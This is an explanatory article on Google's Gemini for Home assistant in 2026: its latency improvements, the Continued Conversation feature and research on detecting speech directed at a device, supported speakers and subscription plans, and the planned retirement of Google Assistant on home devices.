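News reports often described the cut in latency as an increase in speed. Android Authority's *Google Home is finally cleaning up its act* (2026), for example, described common commands as up to 40% faster. Strictly, that is a smaller improvement, because a command that runs 40% faster still takes about 71% of the original time. A two-second wait would fall to about 1.4 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds if latency fell by 40%. Google's notes referred to latency, so 1.2 seconds is the right figure for its best case.

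On 28 April Google announced a separate saving of "up to 1.5 seconds" for controlling lights or plugs. Android Authority's *Gemini for Home is now better at knowing when to ignore you* (2026) reported the saving as 1.5 seconds, without the "up to". A saving of 1.5 seconds is a 40% cut only if the command originally took 3.75 seconds.

| Wait before | After a 30% cut | After a 40% cut | After saving 1.5 seconds |
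|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 1.4 seconds | 1.2 seconds | 0.5 seconds (a 75% cut) |
| 3.75 seconds | 2.6 seconds | 2.25 seconds | 2.25 seconds (a 40% cut) |
| 4 seconds | 2.8 seconds | 2.4 seconds | 2.5 seconds (a 38% cut) |
| 10 seconds | 7 seconds | 6 seconds | 8.5 seconds (a 15% cut) |

The April figure implies a minimum for the missing baseline, at least for some commands. An update cannot save more time than a command takes, so if Google's figure is right, some light or plug commands still took more than 1.5 seconds after the March improvement. CE Pro reasoned similarly and assumed the delays had been at least that long. That holds only for commands that got the full saving, and others may have been faster all along.

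If both maximum savings applied to the same command, a light that took five seconds to respond in early March would have taken three seconds after the first update and 1.5 after the second. Google did not say the savings add up this way, and the two updates may have helped different commands the most.

### Shorter replies

The shorter replies that Google introduced in March for alarms, lists and calendar events can save more time than the cut in latency. "Alarm set for 9 AM" is three words shorter than the old "Alright, I've created an alarm for 9 AM". At about 150 words a minute, an ordinary speaking rate, three words take 1.2 seconds. A 40% cut to a two-second wait would save 0.8 seconds.

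Shorter replies save time without reducing latency. Gemini takes as long as before to set the alarm and begin its reply, but the speaker finishes talking sooner, so the user can move on to the next request.

Predictable wording also helps. An Android Authority writer complained that Gemini's answers varied too much, whereas the writer had known exactly how long each Assistant reply would last. A fixed phrase for alarms addresses part of that complaint.

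On 27 May, Google announced "more complete" answers to factual questions about general knowledge, weather and sports. These probably take longer to hear, but they may save the user from asking a second question.

### Speed updates from March to November

The details of the updates up to 8 June come from Google's release notes. 9to5Google's *Google Home gets another big update with app improvements* quoted the notes for the next update, which McNeal (2026) reported on 23 June in *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant*. The details for the autumn come from Oberoi's reports and two by Keverenge, including *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers* (2026).

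| Date in 2026 | What Google said was faster | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March | Common smart home commands | Up to 40% | Google |
| 31 March | Requests that name a "lamp" or a "light" | None | Google |
| 13 April | Questions about the date and time | None | Google |
| 28 April | Lights and plugs; alarms, timers and reminders | Up to 1.5 seconds, for lights and plugs | Google |
| 11 May | Lights and other devices; alarms and timers | None | Google |
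| 27 May | Everyday commands; stopping and snoozing alarms | None | Google |
| 8 June | Reminders, notes and lists | None | Google |
| 23 June | Alarms, timers and lists; Spotify and YouTube | None | 9to5Google |
| 30 September | Common smart home, media, alarm and timer commands | None | Oberoi |
| 14 October | Matter devices with local control | None | Oberoi |
| 12 November | Timers, alarms and messages broadcast to other speakers | None | Keverenge |
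| 25 November | Common smart home commands, now for all early access users | None | Keverenge |

Google promised to extend the April upgrades beyond English, French and Spanish "soon", but did not mention this again in its notes over the next six weeks. People using the assistant in Italian or Swedish may therefore have had slower responses than those using it in French or Spanish.

Alarms or timers appear in six of the updates after March. Google may have been improving them in small steps, or its earlier fixes may not have worked in every home. Adding up the gains is impossible without figures, and some of the announcements may overlap. On 27 May, for example, Google wrote that daily commands "will become faster", which was partly a promise of future work.

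According to the November notice reported by Keverenge, speed improvements for common smart home commands, such as turning on lights or adjusting a thermostat, had "fully rolled out" to early access users. These may have been the improvements Google announced on 30 September. All those users should therefore have the new software, but the notice does not indicate how fast it is.

Gemini Live, the paid conversation mode, had separate speed upgrades that do not affect how quickly ordinary commands, such as turning on a lamp, take effect. Google made its translation mode faster in March. In November it promised a new and much faster architecture "soon", according to mobiFlip's *Google kündigt schnelleres Gemini Live für Smart Home an* (2026), and a week later it began rolling out the upgrade to subscribers.

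### Why a simple command can be slow

Google has not fully explained the delays, so the following account of how the language model contributes to them is mostly inferred from how such models generally work.

A small program can very quickly sort requests into a fixed set of types, as Assistant did. A language model produces its output one word or part of a word at a time, and each piece takes a lot of computation. It also has to process the request along with its instructions, any recent conversation and probably a list of the devices in the home. If the model reasons before it answers, the user has to wait while it generates extra text they never hear.

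This work helps with requests that have exceptions or several steps, but adds little to simple commands like "turn on the lights". Gizmodo's *Using Gemini to Turn on Your Lights Is Now 40% Faster* likewise argued that large language models "tend to overthink" such tasks. CE Pro compared Gemini's delays with the few seconds that ChatGPT and Claude can spend on complex requests, but said this explanation was unconfirmed.

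Some of Google's fixes fit this account. Google attributed the 1.5-second saving to changes in how it processes "device commands and home layouts", which suggests that processing the record of the home had been taking noticeable time. The separate speed-up for questions about the date and time also fits. Google may now send simple requests to a smaller model, or handle some without a language model, but it has not said so.

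Amazon's Alexa+ also uses language models, but it was much faster than Gemini in two reviews from the summer of 2026. One of the reviewers noted that Alexa+ had once been "painfully slow" too. Google's engineering choices therefore probably account for much of the difference.

Delays can also arise outside the model, while the system waits for the end of the request, when Google's servers are busy, or while the command travels to the device. Google wrote in April that slow response times often come from "hidden connection errors" between its systems and other companies' devices.

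Local control can shorten this last step. In November 2025 Google claimed that Matter lights, plugs and switches responded up to twice as fast when people controlled them locally from its Android app. That figure was for taps on a phone, which need no speech recognition or language model. Oberoi reported that when Google extended local control to more devices through its home hubs in October 2026, it compared the result to "flipping a physical switch". However fast the connection is, the lamp can respond to a spoken command only after Gemini has interpreted it.

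### Outside timings

Gizmodo tested the March update on an old Nest Mini, a small Google speaker. In about half a dozen commands, the lights mostly responded quickly, but the bedroom lights once took four seconds, about as long as before the update. A 40% cut would have reduced that to 2.4 seconds. Questions about the weather took two to three seconds. The 40% figure felt "kind of accurate" to the reviewer, who still found Gemini less fluid than Assistant. Half a dozen commands are too few to confirm the figure, but they show that long pauses could still happen.

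Reviews of the Google Home Speaker came out in the summer, after both updates for which Google gave figures. In early July, Android Central's reviewer found that requests about lights, cameras and the weather generally took about one second, but setting a timer often took 20 to 25 seconds, even though Google had announced faster alarms or timers four times since late April.

The use of a language model alone is unlikely to explain the slow timers, because "set a timer" is no harder to interpret than "turn on the lights", and a timer does not need to connect to another company's device. Restarting the speaker did not fix the problem, and the reviewer concluded that it was almost certainly a bug. Google was aware of the problem.

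Tuohy (2026), in *Google built a great smart speaker, but Gemini isn't ready for it*, tested the speaker for five days. Some requests, occasionally including "Turn on the lights", took close to ten seconds. When Tuohy combined switching off one room, adjusting the thermostat and lighting a second room in one request, Gemini took ten seconds and Alexa+ took under three.

Tuohy found the new speaker no faster than the Nest Audio, an older Google model, which is consistent with Google's servers doing most of the processing. Android Central's reviewer found it faster than most of the other Google speakers in the house, but those included Nest Minis and an original 2016 Google Home, so the two reviewers were comparing it with different hardware.

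*Google Home Speaker Review* (Doud, 2026) reported the slowest times for lights. BGR published it on 18 August under a headline that called the speaker "Solid, Dependable, And Slow". In about two weeks of testing, Gemini took five to ten seconds to turn on a light, compared with about half a second for Alexa+. The review's conclusion described the difference as "five times faster", but those timings make Alexa+ ten to twenty times faster. Two and a half weeks earlier, *Google Home Speaker review* (Morgan, 2026) had reported only that Gemini "can lag slightly".

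Android Central reported a response time of one second, while Doud reported five to ten seconds for the same task on the same model of speaker. The reviewers had different home networks and probably different lights, and Google may have changed its software between the reviews. The timings show that response times could vary widely, but they cannot establish a typical one.

Doud's timings don't disprove Google's claims either, because a percentage cut from an unknown starting point is compatible with almost any result. If Doud's light, which took five seconds to respond, had received both maximum savings, it would have taken nearly 11 seconds in early March. That is possible, since one user on X reported 10 to 15 seconds, but Doud's home may have gained much less than the maximum.

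All these tests took place before the autumn updates. In late November, Keverenge reported that some users were starting to like Gemini more after its responses became noticeably faster, but gave no new measurements.

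## Continued Conversation: follow-up requests without "Hey Google"

Even with faster processing, people still had to say "Hey Google" before every request. On 21 April 2026, two weeks after the expansion to 16 countries, Google began releasing Continued Conversation to everyone in early access. After Gemini replies, the speaker keeps its microphone active so people can ask a follow-up question or give another command straight away.

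Google's announcements describe the wait for a follow-up request as "a few seconds", and its help page gives about ten seconds. The device's lights pulse or glow during that time. If nobody speaks, the microphone turns off.

The feature is free, but someone has to turn it on in the Home app, under Home settings > Gemini for Home voice assistant > Continued Conversation. When an administrator of the home does this, it works on all the home's Google speakers and displays for everyone in the room, including guests. A guest can ask about the weather and then ask to dim the lights without repeating "Hey Google". Results from a person's own email, calendar, notes and lists still require Voice Match, which recognizes household members by voice.

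The microphone does not reopen during a phone call, while an alarm or timer is sounding, or when someone is playing or controlling media. For example, a person who turns the music down by voice has to say "Hey Google" again to turn it down further. Google gives no reason for the media restriction, but a speaker playing a song would have to distinguish the user's voice from the singer's.

### What Assistant's version could already do

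Google Assistant had a feature of the same name, which Americans who used it lost when they switched to Gemini. The earliest to switch went without it for almost six months and could not go back to Assistant. Android Authority's *Google finally fixes one of the biggest reasons to resist upgrading* (2026) lists missing conveniences like this among the reasons some people were in no hurry to switch. Google called the feature one of its users' top requests.

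In its launch post, Google wrote that the old version "simply reopened the microphone for a distinct new question", whereas Gemini keeps the context of the previous exchange. That undersells Assistant, which must have carried over at least some context. In an older help page, Google illustrated Assistant's version with the question "what's the weather like today?", followed by "And what about tomorrow?", which makes no sense without the first question. Google also promised there that Assistant would detect that the conversation was over when the user started talking to someone else. Neither ability was new with Gemini, though Gemini may do both better.

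The differences in language and access are clearer. Assistant's version worked only in US English, while Gemini's works in every language Gemini for Home supports. According to the current help page, each Assistant user has to turn the feature on and set up Voice Match. According to the older page, the feature worked for all users once the primary account holder turned it on, and the listening time was about eight seconds, not ten.

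### Carrying the subject over

To handle a follow-up without a hotword, the assistant has to work out what the new words refer to and whether they were addressed to it. Google had partly solved the first problem before it tackled the second. In the dishwasher example from the October 2025 launch, Gemini kept track of the subject, but the user still had to say "Hey Google" before the second question.

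In Google's main example of Continued Conversation, a user asks, "Hey Google, what's the weather like in Tokyo?" and Gemini answers that it is 65 degrees and sunny. The user then asks, "How about tomorrow?" and Gemini forecasts a high of 60 degrees and a chance of rain.

The follow-up contains a date but no place and no subject. To answer it, the assistant has to do the following:

1. Recognise that "How about" continues the previous request.
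2. Keep two parts of that request, the subject (weather) and the place (Tokyo).
3. Replace the third part, today's date, with tomorrow's.
4. Look up the forecast for the completed request, "What will the weather be like in Tokyo tomorrow?"

Older assistants could do this by storing a request as a form with a few blanks and overwriting one of them, which works as long as the follow-up fits the same form. A language model usually receives the earlier exchange as text with the new request, so it can also handle follow-ups that change the task. In another of Google's examples, the user asks for a recipe, then says either "Give me a different version" or "Add those ingredients to my shopping list". For the second follow-up, Gemini has to connect "those" to the recipe it just gave and switch from cooking advice to updating a list.

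A mistake at the second step of the weather example would be easy to miss. Gemini for Home uses the home's address when a weather question names no place, so if it failed to carry over Tokyo, it could give an accurate forecast for the wrong city. "Tomorrow" can also be ambiguous. At 8 p.m. on a Monday in Chicago, it is already Tuesday morning in Tokyo, so the assistant has to choose whether the user means Tuesday or Wednesday.

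The opposite mistake is to carry over context the user has finished with. If someone turns on the kitchen lights and then says "turn off the lights" on the way to bed, this could be a follow-up about the kitchen or a new command for the whole home. A week after the launch, Google wrote in its release notes that Gemini had become better at telling standalone commands from follow-ups, which would reduce "unnecessary questions". In one of its examples, the user asks about the weather and then "How about in Seattle?", which changes the place and keeps the date, the reverse of the Tokyo exchange.

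### A memory longer than the open microphone

On 23 July, Google set Gemini to keep track of a conversation for 15 minutes. In the release notes reproduced by Droid Life, a user turns on the kitchen lights and a few minutes later says, "Hey Google, dim it to 50%." The microphone has closed by then, so the second command needs the hotword, but "it" still refers to the kitchen lights. Android Authority's *Google's latest update tackles one of voice control's biggest annoyances* (2026) remarked that this sounds basic but that AI can be "inexplicably inflexible" about such things.

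This longer memory applies to all of Gemini for Home, so households that leave Continued Conversation off also benefit. It also makes some of Google's other examples workable, such as its 8 June suggestion to ask for the latest episode from a YouTube channel and then say "play the next one". The microphone does not reopen during playback, so the user would have to start the second request with "Hey Google", but would not have to name the channel again.

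The longer memory was still unreliable. The lost-context bug with the living room lights, which Google fixed only in November, affected requests made well within the 15 minutes. Keverenge thought the fix would matter more in everyday life than the improved bedtime stories in the same update.

### Telling follow-ups from side talk

The second problem is harder because the hotword used to solve it. After the Tokyo forecast, the user might turn to a partner and say "How about tomorrow?", meaning dinner with the neighbours but using the same words as Google's example. A person in the room would notice the turn of the head and the change in tone, but a speaker without a camera has only the sound.

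Google calls such speech "side talk." Researchers call the task of separating it from real requests "device-directed speech detection," and they often compare detectors by their equal error rate.

A detector typically gives each piece of speech a score for how likely it is to be a request. The engineers choose a threshold, and the system accepts anything above it. Suppose a detector hears 100 real follow-ups and 200 pieces of side talk (the figures are invented):

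| Threshold | Real follow-ups it rejects | Side talk it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 of 100 (2%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Middle | 8 of 100 (8%) | 16 of 200 (8%) |
| High | 20 of 100 (20%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |

At the middle threshold the two percentages match, so this detector's equal error rate is 8%. The detector made twice as many mistakes on side talk because there was twice as much of it. A lower equal error rate means a better detector, but it doesn't determine how a product behaves, because a company can choose any threshold.

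### Amazon's detector of 2018

*Device-directed Utterance Detection* (Mallidi, Maas and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector from Amazon that combined three kinds of evidence to recognize speech directed at a device. It was built partly to allow follow-ups without a wake word.

The first was the sound, which a neural network processed in overlapping 25-millisecond slices, allowing it to learn differences in how people talk to devices and to each other. The second was the wording. Another network processed, letter by letter, the speech recogniser's best guess at what the person had said. Requests to a device tend to be short and structured, such as "play popular music", while conversation produces fragments such as "well that's how we had all the training". One of the paper's examples of side talk, "talk to alexa but we're talking to danny right now", even contains the assistant's name.

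The third kind of evidence came from the recogniser's calculations. A recogniser compares many possible transcripts, and when several seem about equally likely, the speech probably does not resemble the requests it was built for. The researchers took 18 such measurements. A final network combined them with the output of the other two and classified the whole utterance.

They trained the system on 350,000 real recordings from voice-controlled devices and tested it on another 50,000. The equal error rate was 9.3% with only the recogniser's measurements, 10.9% with only the sound and 20.1% with only the words. Combining all three lowered it to 5.2%. The words were the weakest evidence, perhaps because the network that processed them had much less data to learn from, but leaving them out raised the combined rate to 6.5%.

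The test set had 38,000 real requests and 12,000 recordings of other speech. With a 5.2% error rate on each, the detector would have rejected nearly 2,000 of the requests and accepted about 620 of the other recordings.

### Google's detector of 2022

A detector that classifies whole utterances may have to wait for the end of the sentence to decide. In *Streaming Intended Query Detection using E2E Modeling for Continued Conversation* (2022), Chang, Prakash and colleagues at Google tried to make the decision earlier by building the detector into the speech recogniser.

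A recogniser of this type learns from recordings paired with transcripts. The researchers added markers to the transcripts, one for speech intended for the device and one for other speech. The recogniser then learned to produce these markers as it transcribed, much as it produces words.

The researchers placed markers after meaningful pieces of a request and at pauses. At the start of a sentence, the system would have only silence to judge by, and at the end, its decision would come too late. In "snooze alarm at 8:00", for example, the marker comes after "alarm", so the system can recognise a request before it hears the time.

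At first the markers raised word errors in the transcripts by 4% in relative terms. The recogniser predicts each word partly from the last few items it has produced, and some of those items were now markers, which didn't help it predict words. The researchers solved this by training the recogniser first, freezing most of it, and then adding a separate output for the markers.

They compared the result with two separate detectors, one that used only sound and one that used sound and words. The times below run from when the user starts speaking to when the system accepts the speech as a request.

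| Detector | Equal error rate | Median decision time | Nine in ten decisions within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 17.2% | 1.20 seconds | 2.16 seconds |
| Sound and words | 11.2% | 1.86 seconds | 2.82 seconds |
| Built into the recogniser | 8.7% | 1.44 seconds | 2.22 seconds |

The paper reports the fall from 11.2% to 8.7% as a 22% relative improvement. Its other main figure, a saving of 600 milliseconds, comes from the last column, which describes the slower decisions. The median saving was 420 milliseconds. The detector that used only sound was even faster, but it made about twice as many errors.

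Google and Amazon used different tests, so Google's 8.7% does not mean that its detector was worse. Amazon tested on recordings of people using real devices. Google asked people to produce the speech, with prompts such as talking to a spouse about food, a television series or politics. It used about 10 million utterances from YouTube as training examples of unintended speech. People talking on YouTube may not sound much like a family in their kitchen, so the error rate there could be quite different.

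### What Gemini for Home uses

Google has not disclosed how Gemini for Home detects side talk. Its launch post said it had "refined how Gemini detects your queries", and Google's *Make chats more natural and efficient with Continued Conversation* credited "improved AI". The current detector may be based on the 2022 one, which was designed for this purpose. Google could equally have moved the decision to a Gemini model, which would have the previous exchange as context.

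Google has said more about how Continued Conversation works on phones. On Pixel phones, according to Google's help page, Assistant's version uses speech and the phone's motion sensors, and setting the phone down ends the conversation. A stationary speaker can't use motion in this way.

Google's announcements also gave no error rates. Google promised "fewer accidental activations" and fewer "uninvited responses" but did not say how many there had been or what it was comparing with.

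### Newer research

Research since 2022 has gone in two directions. One is to make detectors small enough to run on the device. In *Adaptive Knowledge Distillation for Device-Directed Speech Detection* (2025), Chi, Pesce and colleagues at Apple trained a small detector to imitate the internal representations of a large speech recognition model. This improved the detector's equal error rate by 19% for follow-ups without a keyword and by 26% for requests that began with one, compared with training the same detector without the large model.

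The other approach is to use a much larger model. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) describes SELMA, a system that uses a single model with about eight billion parameters to detect the hotword, identify speech meant for the device and transcribe it. The paper also cites follow-up detectors that take the previous request into account. That should help with questions like "How about tomorrow?", which are much more likely to be meant for the device after a request for a weather forecast than after one for a kitchen timer.

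Two benchmarks from the autumn of 2026 test whether voice models stay silent when they should. *Duplex-MPE* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,000 scenes in which three or four people talk near an assistant called Aria. They mention Aria without wanting anything, talk to each other and think aloud, and in each scene one person makes a request that Aria should answer. Each scene has one version in which the request includes Aria's name and another in which only the context shows whom the speaker is addressing.

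They tested eight openly available speech models, none of them from Google. Some talked often but gave wrong answers or spoke when they should have stayed silent. The researchers also gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a written transcript with every speaker labelled. It responded 64.3 percentage points more often when the request included the name. So even with a perfect transcript, the model relied heavily on the name, a cue that Continued Conversation removes.

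Gemini for Home moved to Gemini 3.1 in May, but this result doesn't come from a test of Google's speakers. The assistant may use a different version of the model and has its own instructions. Its task is also easier in one respect, because it has to consider speech without a hotword only in the few seconds after a reply, when a follow-up is fairly likely.

*DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 voice models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. It split the task of ignoring side talk into two parts. The model must stay silent during irrelevant speech, and its next answer must leave out anything it picked up from that speech. For example, if a child asks for ice cream while a cook is dictating a shopping list, an assistant that says nothing to the child but adds ice cream to the list passes the first part and fails the second. The models performed unevenly across the benchmark's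 conversational skills and were weak at this kind of follow-through.

### The cost of each mistake

If a detector is too strict, it rejects real follow-ups and the assistant seems unresponsive. If it is too lenient, the assistant interrupts people who are talking to each other, which Chang and colleagues called "a very jarring experience". The assistant also wastes computing power processing speech that wasn't meant for it.

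In a home, a false acceptance is worse than a missed follow-up. Someone whose follow-up fails can say "Hey Google" and repeat it, which is annoying but no worse than not having the feature. A false acceptance can turn off a lamp or change a shopping list, and the people in the room may not know why. This favors a strict threshold, but if the feature often missed follow-ups, people would soon go back to using the hotword.

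The right threshold also depends on how much side talk there is. In a busy kitchen where the open microphone picks up 20 follow-ups and 80 remarks between family members, the invented detector with an 8% equal error rate would accept about 18 of the follow-ups and six of the remarks. About a quarter of Gemini's responses would then be to people who were not talking to it. Someone who lives alone and rarely talks on the phone would hardly notice the same detector's mistakes.

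According to Google's help page, owners can adjust the sensitivity to "Hey Google", but the page mentions no similar control for follow-ups. A household that finds the interruptions too frequent can turn Continued Conversation off, which also removes the privacy concerns of a microphone that stays open after each reply.

### Changes from April to October

Google kept working on how Gemini handles side talk after the launch. The update of 28 April, a week later, used context to help Gemini ignore irrelevant speech. On 8 June Google described Gemini as "more resilient at ignoring background speech", and on 23 June, according to McNeal, it announced a similar improvement. The update of 30 September improved the filtering of background conversation again, this time because Gemini was ignoring real commands. So many updates in five months suggest that the detection in the first version needed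 a lot of work. Without error rates, it is impossible to tell how much it improved.

The June update also reduced accidental hotword triggers, which start unwanted conversations. This problem is separate from side talk, which prolongs a conversation that someone meant to start.

People can end a conversation by letting the ten seconds run out, talking to someone else, or saying "Thank you", "Stop" or "I'm done". From 23 June, "Stop" or "No thanks" after a follow-up question would also end it. This matters when Gemini ends a reply by offering more help, because "No thanks" declines the offer without making another request.

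The June change may have contributed to the error that Google fixed in October, in which "stop" ended the conversation instead of silencing an alarm, but Google did not explain the cause. Oberoi reported that since the October update, Gemini also answers a polite ending such as "Thank you" with a brief goodbye, but makes no closing remark when someone tells it to stop talking.

### How Gemini Live differs

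Gemini Live, the paid conversation mode, also lets people talk without repeating the hotword, but they have to start it by saying "Hey Google, let's chat". A chime confirms that the session has begun, and Gemini then listens for up to 15 seconds after each reply. Users can interrupt it mid-sentence, which Google's help page does not list as possible in Continued Conversation. They can resume a chat within an hour of leaving it by saying "Hey Google, let's chat again".

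Google designed Live, a paid feature, for long discussions, such as planning a dinner or making up a story with a child. Until November 2026 it could not carry out household commands, although the free Continued Conversation feature could. A cook who was discussing a recipe with Live and wanted a timer had to say "Hey Google, set a timer", which ended the chat.

On 25 November, Google began rolling out an upgrade that lets subscribers set timers, add reminders and control smart home devices without leaving the chat. Keverenge reported that the upgrade would reach subscribers over the following weeks, so some may still have had the old version in early December.

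| | Continued Conversation on Assistant | Continued Conversation on Gemini | Gemini Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Free | Free | Needs Google Home Premium |
| How it starts | Any request after "Hey Google" | Any request after "Hey Google" | "Hey Google, let's chat" |
| Listening time after a reply | About 8 or 10 seconds, depending on the help page | About 10 seconds | Up to 15 seconds |
| Languages | US English | All Gemini for Home languages | All Gemini for Home languages |
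| Who can use it | People with Voice Match who turn it on | Everyone in the home | Everyone in the home |
| Interrupting a reply | No | No | Yes |
| Household commands | Yes | Yes | Some, since the November upgrade |

Continued Conversation also works on all of Google's speakers and displays, while some older models cannot run Live. For a household that mostly wants to turn off the lights and then set an alarm, Live's upgrade adds little to the free feature. It is more useful to someone who needs to turn on the oven light during a long chat about dinner. Before the upgrade, Live could not run while music was playing, and Keverenge's report does not mention any change.

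## Supported devices, paid plans and the end of Google Assistant

Gemini Live does not run on some of Google's older speakers and requires a paid plan on newer ones. The ordinary voice assistant is free and works on more devices. In October 2025, Kattukaran (2025) promised in a Q&A on Google's community forum that it would come to every speaker and display Google had made since 2016. Grush wrote in December 2026 that all of Google's own speakers had it. The table is based on the list on Google's help page in August.

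| Device | Ordinary assistant | Gemini Live, with a paid plan |
|---|---|---|
| Google Home Speaker (2026) | Yes | Yes |
| Nest Hub (2nd generation), Nest Hub Max, Nest Audio, Nest Mini (2nd generation) | Yes | Yes |
| Nest Hub (1st generation), Home Mini (1st generation) | Yes | Since July 2026 |
| Google Home (2016), Home Max, Nest Wifi point | Yes | No |
| Speakers from other makers | Promised, but many still wait | No |

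The names are easy to mix up. "Google Home" is the original speaker from 2016, "Google Home Speaker" is the 2026 model, and the Google Home app controls both. The Nest Wifi point is a Wi-Fi extender with a speaker inside.

The Pixel Tablet, which works as a smart display when docked, is not on the list. In August, 9to5Google reported that it was unclear when the docked tablet would get Gemini.

### Live on older devices and the 2026 speaker

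At the US launch, Kattukaran named only four devices that could run Live: the Nest Audio, the second-generation Nest Mini, the second-generation Nest Hub and the Nest Hub Max. On 27 July 2026, Morgan (2026) reported in *Your old Google Home device is getting Gemini Live* that Google was extending Live to first-generation speakers and displays. According to Google's August list, this included the Home Mini and the first Nest Hub but not the original Google Home, although it is also a first-generation speaker.

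According to Grush, the hardware of the three remaining speakers "isn't up for the job". Size and price don't indicate which speakers qualify, since the small Home Mini can run Live and the much larger Home Max cannot.

The Google Home Speaker went on sale on 25 June 2026 for $99.99. Chen and Alexander called it Google's first audio device built for Gemini. Two of the speakers can pair with Google's television box, the Google TV Streamer, for surround sound. Google lists the same "complete" assistant for the new speaker and the second-generation Nest Mini, so someone who replaces that Nest Mini gets better sound and newer hardware but no major new assistant feature.

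Google had stopped making the Nest Mini and Nest Audio by the time the new speaker reached shops, according to *Google Retires Nest Mini and Nest Audio* (Gonzales, 2026). The company told owners that support was not ending yet.

### What is free and what costs money

Most of what people ask a smart speaker to do is free, including Continued Conversation. The Google Home Premium subscription mainly adds Gemini Live and camera features.

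| | No subscription | Standard plan | Advanced plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price in the US | Free | $10 a month or $100 a year | $20 a month or $200 a year |
| Price in Ireland and France | Free | €10 a month or €100 a year | €18 a month or €180 a year |
| Voice assistant | Home control, music and other media, alarms, timers, answers, calendar, notes, lists, reminders, Continued Conversation | Adds Gemini Live | Adds spoken Home Brief and questions about camera footage |
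| Google Home app | Basic use of Ask Home | Adds Help me create | Adds written descriptions of camera events and searches of past footage |
| Camera recordings | No extended history | 30 days of events | 60 days of events and 10 days of continuous video |

The US prices come from Neowin's *Goodbye Nest Aware, Google launches new smart home subscription*, a report on the 2025 launch. Standard still cost $10 a month in the second quarter of 2026, according to Google's (2026) fact sheet for the subscription. The euro prices come from Google's French store in June 2026 and its Irish store in September. In all three countries, a year's subscription costs the same as ten monthly payments.

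Almost all of the Advanced plan's extra features require cameras, so a household without any has little reason to buy it. For that household, the Standard plan mainly provides Live and automations created from a typed description. A year of Standard costs about as much as the new speaker.

Buyers of the speaker could get Standard free for six months if they had never subscribed and claimed the offer by 30 September, according to Google's (2026) fact sheet for the device. The trial ends automatically unless the customer renews. For people who set up the speaker on the day it went on sale, the trial ends in late December 2026.

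Google includes the Standard plan in AI Pro, its general AI subscription, which cost $19.99 a month in early 2026 according to Android Central's *Google is finally bringing a cheaper AI Plus subscription to the US*. AI Pro subscribers have to activate the benefit, and they can upgrade to Advanced for another $10 a month. The more expensive AI Ultra subscription includes Advanced.

### One decision for the whole home

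The switch to Gemini cannot be undone, and it covers every compatible speaker and display in the home, including any added later. A household therefore cannot keep one compatible speaker on Assistant for someone who is used to it.

Google offers ten voices, but Kattukaran confirmed that each home can use only one at a time.

Google upgrades each home separately, although Grush describes the upgrade as happening "at the account level". Someone with two homes can therefore try Gemini in one and keep Assistant in the other, at least until August 2027.

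Phone users could go back to Assistant until Google began removing it from phones on 4 September 2026. Home users never had that option, and Google has not explained why.

To reassure hesitant users, Kattukaran wrote in October 2025 that Gemini could perform all the actions Assistant could, though it might respond differently. That may have been true of individual commands, but Americans who relied on Assistant's Continued Conversation lost it for months. A household that depended on a particular feature was better off checking that Gemini had it before switching.

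### Speakers from other makers

Companies such as Lenovo, JBL and Insignia sold speakers and displays with Assistant built in. In 2025 Google said it was "working with" such companies to bring Gemini to their devices. By August 2026 Google promised on its help page that "third-party speakers" would get most features, but not Live. It did not list models or dates.

The upgrade has reached these devices unevenly. Grush found reports of it on Insignia and Lenovo products, including the Lenovo Smart Display, but Grush's own Lenovo display and a JBL Link View smart display had not received it.

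A device like this keeps running Assistant after the rest of the home has moved to Gemini. Grush's JBL display could still control lights and other devices, but it more often failed to understand searches and other general requests. The household then has two assistants that respond to "Hey Google", so the same request may work in one room and fail in another.

Google wrote the Assistant software for many of its partners' devices, which should make them easier to upgrade. Sonos's wireless speakers are the big exception, according to Grush. They have their own features and commands, which can break completely when a household switches to Gemini. Grush expects the speakers to get Gemini eventually but advises owners to wait for official support.

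Posts on Sonos's community forum fit that advice. In *What is Sonos plan for transitioning from Google Assistant to Gemini*, one owner had to move to Amazon's Alexa after the upgrade and found the result "disjointed". Another recalled that Sonos had left Assistant off its newer models because it considered Google's new demands unworkable. If that is right, the problem mainly affects owners of older Sonos speakers.

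Speakers could also fail for people who stayed on Assistant. In autumn 2026, a user in the thread *Google Assistant is now Gemini what this means for Sonos* who had not switched got error messages from a Sonos speaker while a Nest Mini worked normally. This is only weak evidence that Google was neglecting Assistant, because another user there with similar trouble later suspected their own Wi-Fi.

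### The deadline of 2 August 2027

In his forum answers, Kattukaran had called the upgrade optional "at this time". Google ended that option on 20 November 2026, when it announced on the same forum that it was "retiring Google Assistant on home devices on August 2, 2027", as Schenck reported. Google calls the result its "One Voice Experience". *Google Is Shutting Down the Nest App and Assistant on Speakers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google wants to concentrate its engineering and security work on a single modern system.

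The announcement gave households a little over eight months' notice. They can still choose when to switch, and waiting may help, since Google may fix more faults and more speakers from other makers may get support. But Assistant ends on 2 August, and anyone who dislikes Gemini will then have to use another company's speakers or go without voice control. Until that date, households that switch also give up the option of staying with Assistant, because they can't switch back.

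It is unclear what will happen to homes where no one has switched to Gemini by then. Google could switch them automatically, or their speakers could stop answering until someone completes the setup. According to Schenck, people can do this in the Home app or on Google's website. Elderly people who have a speaker but no smartphone or computer may need help.

Gemini for Home was still in early access when Google announced the date for ending Google Assistant. In May, Google was still excluding homes with Workspace or Family Link child accounts. Unless Google admits these households before the deadline, they will lose Google Assistant without getting access to its replacement.

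The Nest app, the older app for Google's thermostats and cameras, will stop working earlier, on 25 January 2027, according to the same announcement. People who still have separate Nest accounts need to move them to Google accounts. Faisal reported that Google plans to start deleting the remaining Nest accounts on 25 March, along with their data and subscriptions.

Walker (2026), in *Poll*, wrote that several readers who commented on Android Authority's report of the shutdown did not see Gemini as an upgrade. A poll in Grush's article had received only 29 votes, with about eight for moving to another platform and six for switching to Gemini. Ten voters had no Google smart home devices. The group is far too small and self-selected to predict what owners will do.

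### Countries and languages without a replacement

Early access to Gemini for Home covers 20 countries and ten languages. Google Assistant is available in more countries and more languages. For example, Assistant works on speakers in Hindi, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese, which Gemini for Home does not support.

Some of these gaps should be easier to close than others. Gemini for Home already works in English, so Google mainly has to launch it in India to reach English-speaking households there. In Brazil, it also has to add Portuguese.

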